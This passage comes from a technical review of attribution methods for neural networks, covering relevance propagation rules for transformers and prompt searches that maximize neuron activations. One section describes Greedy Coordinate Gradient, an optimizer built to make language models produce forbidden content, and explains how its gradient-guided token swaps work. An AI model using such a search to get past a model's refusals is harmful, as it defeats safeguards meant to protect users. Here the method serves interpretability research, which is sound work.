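Encoded absences can also undermine attempts to correct a biased network. In a public dataset of skin lesions, benign lesions often appear next to colorful patches, and a classifier can learn to use the patches instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this bias by adding patches to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

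One remedy is to penalize the network during training for giving relevance to the patches. The usual penalty covers only the correct class, so it discourages the network from using a patch as evidence for "benign". But the network can still use the lack of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Hesse and colleagues therefore added the relevance of the patch to the other class:

loss = classification error + λ·(A_benign + A_malignant)

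where each A is the average absolute relevance inside the patch for that class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They doubled the weight of the single-class penalty to make the comparison fairer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two classes and five training runs.

| Training method | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 2% | 51% |
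| Penalty for the correct class | 92% | 41% | 77% |
| Penalty for both classes | 89% | 59% | 81% |

On images without patches, the penalty for both classes matched the 81% accuracy of a network trained on unbiased data. Hesse and colleagues conclude that this penalty removed the bias, but accuracy on images without patches doesn't measure how the network responds to a patch. For malignant lesions, accuracy fell from 88% without patches to 43% with them. The single-class penalty achieved only 17% with patches, so accounting for the absence removed part of the bias that the usual method had missed. Accuracy on reversed patches also improved when only half of the training images had the bias (from 46% to 64%) and, to a lesser extent, with a vision transformer (from 56% to 60%).

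Hesse and colleagues caution that attributions are noisy and that negative relevance does not prove that the network encodes a feature's absence. They added patches to malignant images and measured a skin classifier's output for "malignant". The average output fell from −0.06 to −0.73, and the negative relevance rose from about 927 to 1,469. The fall in output confirms that the patches suppress the "malignant" output, but the high starting value shows that a heatmap can contain a lot of negative relevance even without a patch.

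They also describe their setups as simple and tested only image classifiers. Adding a feature to a photograph always covers something else, so their interventions only approximate the definition. Explaining every class on images from every other class would require a lot of computation for a dataset such as ImageNet. They suggest using minimization to find likely suppressors first, then computing heatmaps only for images that contain them.

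## Transformers and language models (2022 to 2026)

In the networks discussed so far, most units apply a simple function to a weighted sum, and the weights are the same for every input. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also contain operations in which one activation multiplies or divides another. The 2015 derivation of deep Taylor decomposition has no rule for these operations. Activation maximization is harder to use on language models for a different reason, which is that text can't be changed gradually as pixels can.

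### What a transformer adds

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention heads then move information between tokens. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, write the output of a head at position j as

y_j = Σ_i p_ij·x_i

where x_i is the embedding of token i and p_ij is an attention weight. The attention weights come from applying softmax, the function that also turns logits into probabilities, to a set of matching scores. Each score is a product of two vectors, a key computed from token i and a query computed from token j. The attention weights therefore act like ordinary weights but change with every input.

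Transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by the standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(variance + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

### Where conservation breaks

Ali and colleagues start from gradient × input, which conserves relevance in ReLU networks without biases. Conservation fails when inputs are multiplied together. If f = a·b with a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6, but gradient × input assigns 6 to each input, for a total of 12.

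Ali and colleagues prove that total relevance changes across a whole attention head by a term that depends on the covariance between the matching scores and the embeddings. This covariance is unlikely to be zero, because the scores are computed from the embeddings. As a result, the heatmap can overweight some heads and underweight others.

Layer normalization loses almost everything. The total relevance below it equals the total above it multiplied by

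1 − variance / (variance + ε)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, about a millionth of the relevance remains, because normalization removes scale. The inputs (3, 1) and (6, 2) both normalize to (1, −1), so scaling the input leaves the output unchanged, and gradient × input measures how the output changes as the input is scaled.

The effect shows up in trained networks. In a graph transformer that classified digits, the gradient × input scores were supposed to add up to the output, but their sum was almost anticorrelated with it.

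### Treating the attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues, two of whom helped develop deep Taylor decomposition, restore conservation by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants during the backward pass. Attention and layer normalization then become weighted sums, so the basic LRP rule applies to them.

Suppose an attention head combines two tokens with values 4 and 2, using weights 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 3.5, of which the first token receives 3 and the second receives 0.5. For layer normalization with the input (3, 1), the first output is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5.

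The method needs no special backward code. Users mark the two quantities as constants and run gradient × input. This took 0.012 seconds per sentence instead of 0.017 because the gradient became simpler.

Ali and colleagues tested this on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. In one test on text, they began with a sentence of "unknown" tokens, put the original tokens back in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. A faster rise gives a higher score, which is better.

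| Treated as constant | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | BACE molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient × input) | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.645 |
| Standard deviation | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 |

Using both constants gave the best score on all nine datasets, both in this test and in one that removed the least relevant tokens first. Most of the gain came from the constant in layer normalization. Treating only the attention weights as constant sometimes made the scores slightly worse.

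Because the repair treats the attention weights as constants, no relevance flows to the queries and keys, and the heatmap cannot show why a head attended to one token rather than another.

### The AttnLRP rules

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) try to explain the attention weights too. They expand each operation around a reference point and put whatever doesn't belong to any single input into a constant term, which they treat like a bias.

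For the softmax, the reference point is the input itself. If z_i are the scores and s_i the softmax outputs, the derivative of s_j with respect to z_i is s_j·(1 − s_j) when i = j and −s_j·s_i otherwise. Multiplying each derivative by z_i and by R_j/s_j, then adding up over all outputs j, gives

R_i = z_i·(R_i′ − s_i·Σ_j R_j′)

where R′ is the relevance arriving from above. The constant term absorbs the rest. Achtibat and colleagues argue that a softmax should have such a term, because with N inputs of zero it still outputs 1/N.

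For a product of N factors, an expansion around the input gives every factor the full output, as with 2·3 above. The method either drops the constant term or divides it equally among the factors, and both choices give each factor 1/N of the relevance. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same result. For normalization, the method uses zero as the reference point. Each output's derivative with respect to the other inputs is zero at that point, so all its relevance goes to the matching input.

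| Operation | Reference point | Constant term | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Any point | Absorbs relevance | ε rule |
| Softmax | The input | Absorbs relevance | Formula above |
| Product of N factors | The input | Dropped or divided equally | 1/N to each factor |
| Normalization | Zero | Dropped or divided equally | Relevance passes unchanged |
| Activation function with one input | None needed | None | Relevance passes unchanged |

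In the two-token example, the products contribute 3 and 0.5 to the output. Half of each contribution goes to the token's value and half to its attention weight, so the weights receive 1.5 and 0.25. If the scores are 1.10 and 0, which produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the softmax rule passes about 0.21 to the first score and nothing to the second. The constant term absorbs the remaining 1.54.

Sixt and Landgraf's objection to deep Taylor decomposition also applies here, because the entries in the table use different reference points and treat the constant term differently, and Taylor's theorem gives no reason to choose one over another. In the example, adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the scores' relevances from (0.21, 0) to (0.39, −0.19). The product rule's result depends on how a program groups its multiplications. For 2·3·4 = 24, a single three-way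 product gives each factor 8, while multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the factors 6, 6 and 12.

Achtibat and colleagues let the constant term absorb relevance at the softmax to avoid numerical instability. Earlier methods forced conservation there, which can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next step then divides by a number close to zero. On the language model LLaMa 2-7b, two such methods produced relevances between about −10¹⁵ and 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

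### How well AttnLRP performs, and what it costs

In their main test, Achtibat and colleagues set inputs to zero, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the gap between the two curves of the model's output. On a question-answering dataset, they also counted how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer. Rollout, one of the methods in the table, combines attention weights across layers.

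| Method | Vision transformer (gap) | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia (gap) | Mixtral 8x7b, answers | Flan-T5-XL, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 2.53 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

The new attention rules contribute little to the vision result. AttnLRP uses the γ rule in the linear layers of vision transformers, where gradients are noisy, and Ali and colleagues' method reached 6.06 once it used the γ rule too. The new rules matter more in language models. On Mixtral, adding them to the attention layers raised the figure from 50% to 70%. Also adding them to products in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, raised it to 78%, and adding them to the layers that route tokens between parts of the model raised it to 96%.

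The answer test assumes that the model relies only on the answer's own words, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely accurate. Replacing embeddings with zeros also creates inputs unlike ordinary text, just as adding colored squares to photographs creates inputs unlike ordinary photographs.

AttnLRP needs a fixed number of passes through the network regardless of text length, while methods that remove one token at a time need a pass for each token. But AttnLRP uses more memory. A machine with four 40-gigabyte processors could run the removal method but not AttnLRP on a 70-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens.

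### Relevance for position

A transformer by itself treats its tokens as an unordered set, so designers add information about position. Some models add a position vector to each embedding, while others rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier methods leave this information out of the heatmap.

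For position vectors, they divide each feature's relevance between the token embedding and the position vector in proportion to their values. If a feature has an embedding value of 3, a position value of 1 and a relevance of 8, the embedding gets 6 and the position gets 2. For rotations, they use AttnLRP's product rule, which assigns half the relevance to the rotation. They collect positional relevance separately in each layer and add it to the token's total at the end.

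The paper's clearest argument uses a constructed attention head whose query, key and value weights are all zero. The head's output comes from a bias and a distance-based weighting, so position alone determines where it attends. The older rules assign zero relevance to every token, even though the output is not zero. In three vision transformers, positional relevance made up 9% to 22% of total relevance.

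Bakish and colleagues then compared their method with AttnLRP on language models trained to classify film reviews. They restored tokens in order of relevance and measured the error in the output, where lower is better.

| Model | AttnLRP | Position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7b | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, compressed | 11.35 | 10.73 | 10.14 |
| Tiny-LLaMa | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |

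Heatmaps based on position alone did better than AttnLRP in all three cases, and for Tiny-LLaMa they also did better than the combined method. On LLaMa 3-8b, without any training for the task, the combined method reduced the error by about 8% on multiple-choice questions and 3% on predicting the next word of Wikipedia text.

It is less clear that accounting for position produced the gains. The final heatmap keeps only positive relevance, so it no longer has to sum to the output, even though conservation was a main reason for the new rules. The method's performance also depends heavily on collecting relevance separately in each layer. Without this step, it did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures for LLaMa 2-7b. In vision transformers, the method was better at identifying unimportant regions but worse in half of the tests that removed the most important regions first.

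### Rules for operations instead of architectures

Each new architecture has so far needed its own code. AttnLRP's software, for instance, contains a modified copy of every model family it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which defines rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Training software already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients, and DynamicLRP follows the same graph backwards.

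The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so the software doesn't store a or b, but a relevance rule needs both values to divide the relevance of c between them. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backwards until it reaches operations whose stored values let it recompute a and b. It then divides the relevance and passes it down the path it has already covered.

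DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of 31,465 graph nodes from 15 architectures, including speech models and non-transformers. On the question-answering dataset, the token with the highest relevance was part of the answer 93.70% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large. DynamicLRP scored 1.77 in a removal test on an image network, compared with 1.69 for a specialized program.

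A propagation rule can handle an operation and still assign relevance incorrectly. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the inputs' absolute values. If a = 5 and b = −2, the sum is 3, and dividing a relevance of 3 this way gives about 2.14 to a and 0.86 to b. So b receives positive relevance even though it lowered the sum. In 2015, Bach and colleagues used almost the same division as an example of a decomposition that conserves total relevance but is not meaningful. Transformers add the output of each block to its input, so this choice of rule could affect every layer.

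### Checking internal units by intervention

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to hidden units, so researchers can test the scores by changing those units. Achtibat and colleagues gave the language model Phi-1.5 the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completed with "Arctic". Neuron 3948 in layer 17 was among the most relevant. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about cold temperatures, and its outgoing weights raised the model's scores for words such as "freezing" and "skiing".

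They then switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another that had been relevant when the model predicted "sweets". The model now wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness changed the answer to "desert".

A heatmap shows how a rule divides one output, and it can disagree with an intervention, which measures what the network does after a change. The two disagree in the two-layer example network, where u1 = max(0, h1 + h2), u2 = max(0, 2·h1 − h2) and f = u1 + u2. At the input (2, 1), h1 and h2 are both 3, so f is 9.

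| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, z-plus rule | 6 | 3 |
| Relevance, basic rule | 9 | 0 |
| Fall in f when the unit is set to zero | 6 | 0 |

The z-plus rule correctly predicts the effect of removing h1, and the basic rule correctly predicts the effect of removing h2. Neither predicts both.

Interventions also have limits. In their candy example, Achtibat and colleagues switched off one neuron and amplified another, so the result does not show what the cold neuron contributes by itself. Strong amplification can also produce activations that never occur on ordinary text. The experiment shows that manipulating these neurons can change the answer, but not that the model normally relies on them.

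A gentler intervention, activation patching, replaces a unit's activation with its value for another input. For the input (1, 1), h1 is 1. Putting that value into the run for (2, 1) lowers f from 9 to 4, a change of −5. Testing every unit this way requires many runs, so researchers often estimate the effect by multiplying the change in activation by a gradient. The 2025 paper *RelP* introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a factor from relevance propagation. The paper used it to find circuits in language models, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. In the example, h1 changes by −2. The basic rule's factor is 9/3 = 3, which gives an estimate of −6, and the z-plus rule's factor is 6/3 = 2, which gives −4. The basic rule overestimates the effect because u2 switches off partway through the change in h1, and the z-plus rule underestimates it because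 its factor understates how strongly h1 affects u2. Such estimates can help researchers decide which units to test, but measuring the effect requires replacing the activation.

The same check would help with heatmaps of input text. Ali and colleagues used relevance to look for bias in a sentiment classifier, and found that names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed film reviews towards a positive rating, and "chan" and "castro" towards a negative one. They preferred this method to testing the classifier on template sentences, which might be unlike the training data. Swapping the names within the original reviews would test directly whether they have these effects.

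### Searching for text that activates a unit

Gradient ascent changes an image in small steps, but tokens are discrete and can't be changed this way. According to *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024), earlier researchers optimized the embeddings and then replaced them with the nearest real tokens, which could greatly reduce the activation.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method designed to make language models produce forbidden content, uses the gradient only to suggest token replacements. It estimates the effect of a swap as the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two embeddings. If the gradient at one position is (2, −1) and a swap changes the embedding from (1, 0) to (3, 1), the estimate is 2·2 − 1·1 = 3. The estimate can be badly wrong because a swap is a large step, so the method runs the model on each candidate before choosing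 one.

Without a further constraint, the winning prompts are usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore maximize

f(t) − λ·H(t)

where f(t) is the activation for prompt t, and H(t) is its average cross-entropy, a measure of how improbable a language model finds each token given the ones before it. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10.
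2. Use gradients to list the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 variants of every prompt, each with one token replaced.
4. Run the model on all the variants and keep the best one for each λ.
5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt to escape local optima.

The resulting prompts range from fluent to strongly activating. One neuron in Pythia-12B had an activation of 7.34 for a fairly natural prompt ending in "so for example", with a cross-entropy of 3.48, and an activation of 10.16 for a much stranger prompt, with a cross-entropy of 8.16. The strange prompt scores higher when λ = 0.5 (6.08 against 5.60), but the natural one scores higher when λ = 1 (3.86 against 2.00).

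The search showed that this neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to the Spanish "ejemplo", and that combinations such as "i.e. for example" activate it more than either phrase alone. Dataset examples would probably not have revealed this. At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is typical of real text, the synthesized prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens.

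Even so, only the neuron's activations above 5 come mainly from example-related phrases. Many unrelated prompts produce lower activations, which a search for the maximum would miss. The search is also unreliable. Across 60 runs from different starting prompts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the strongest prompts contained list numbers, "depending" and words such as "subsystem", and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does.

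They also maximized random directions in seven layers. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO found stronger responses than a scan of 100 million tokens of real text. When they allowed only prompts about as probable as real text, the scan did slightly better. Much of EPO's advantage therefore came from unusual text. Such text helps show how a model might respond to strange inputs, but it is less useful for explaining the model's ordinary behavior.

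### A later search, and whether fluency helps

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested such searches on 486 features from sparse autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They found that tokens ranked highly by the gradient were not much more likely than other candidates to improve the prompt, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

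The ADAPT method first builds prompts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. It then alternates at random between swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps chosen using the model. It keeps three groups of prompts that do not compete with one another, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. ADAPT found a higher activation than EPO for 78.6% of the features, and than Greedy Coordinate Gradient for 70.4%.

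Cardoso and colleagues also questioned the need for fluent text. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 to 5 by how clearly each prompt showed the feature's known pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to Greedy Coordinate Gradient did not significantly change the ratings. Ratings correlated with activation strength (0.645), and the great majority of prompts that activated a feature more strongly than the best dataset example were interpretable, despite being gibberish.

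This differs from images, where a search without a prior usually gives unreadable results. The reason may be that each token is already readable, so a prompt can contain the right word in the middle of nonsense. But the raters also saw an explanation of each feature and its top dataset examples, and it is easier to recognize a known pattern in gibberish than to discover an unknown one. Fluent prompts might still help with discovery.

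*ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of search, introduced two extensions of EPO with stronger priors for text. One uses a language model to suggest variations of the current prompts. The other keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and uses a second model to rewrite the text around them. As with image generators, the added words may reflect the second model's prior, so researchers need to remove or replace them to find out whether the feature responds to them.
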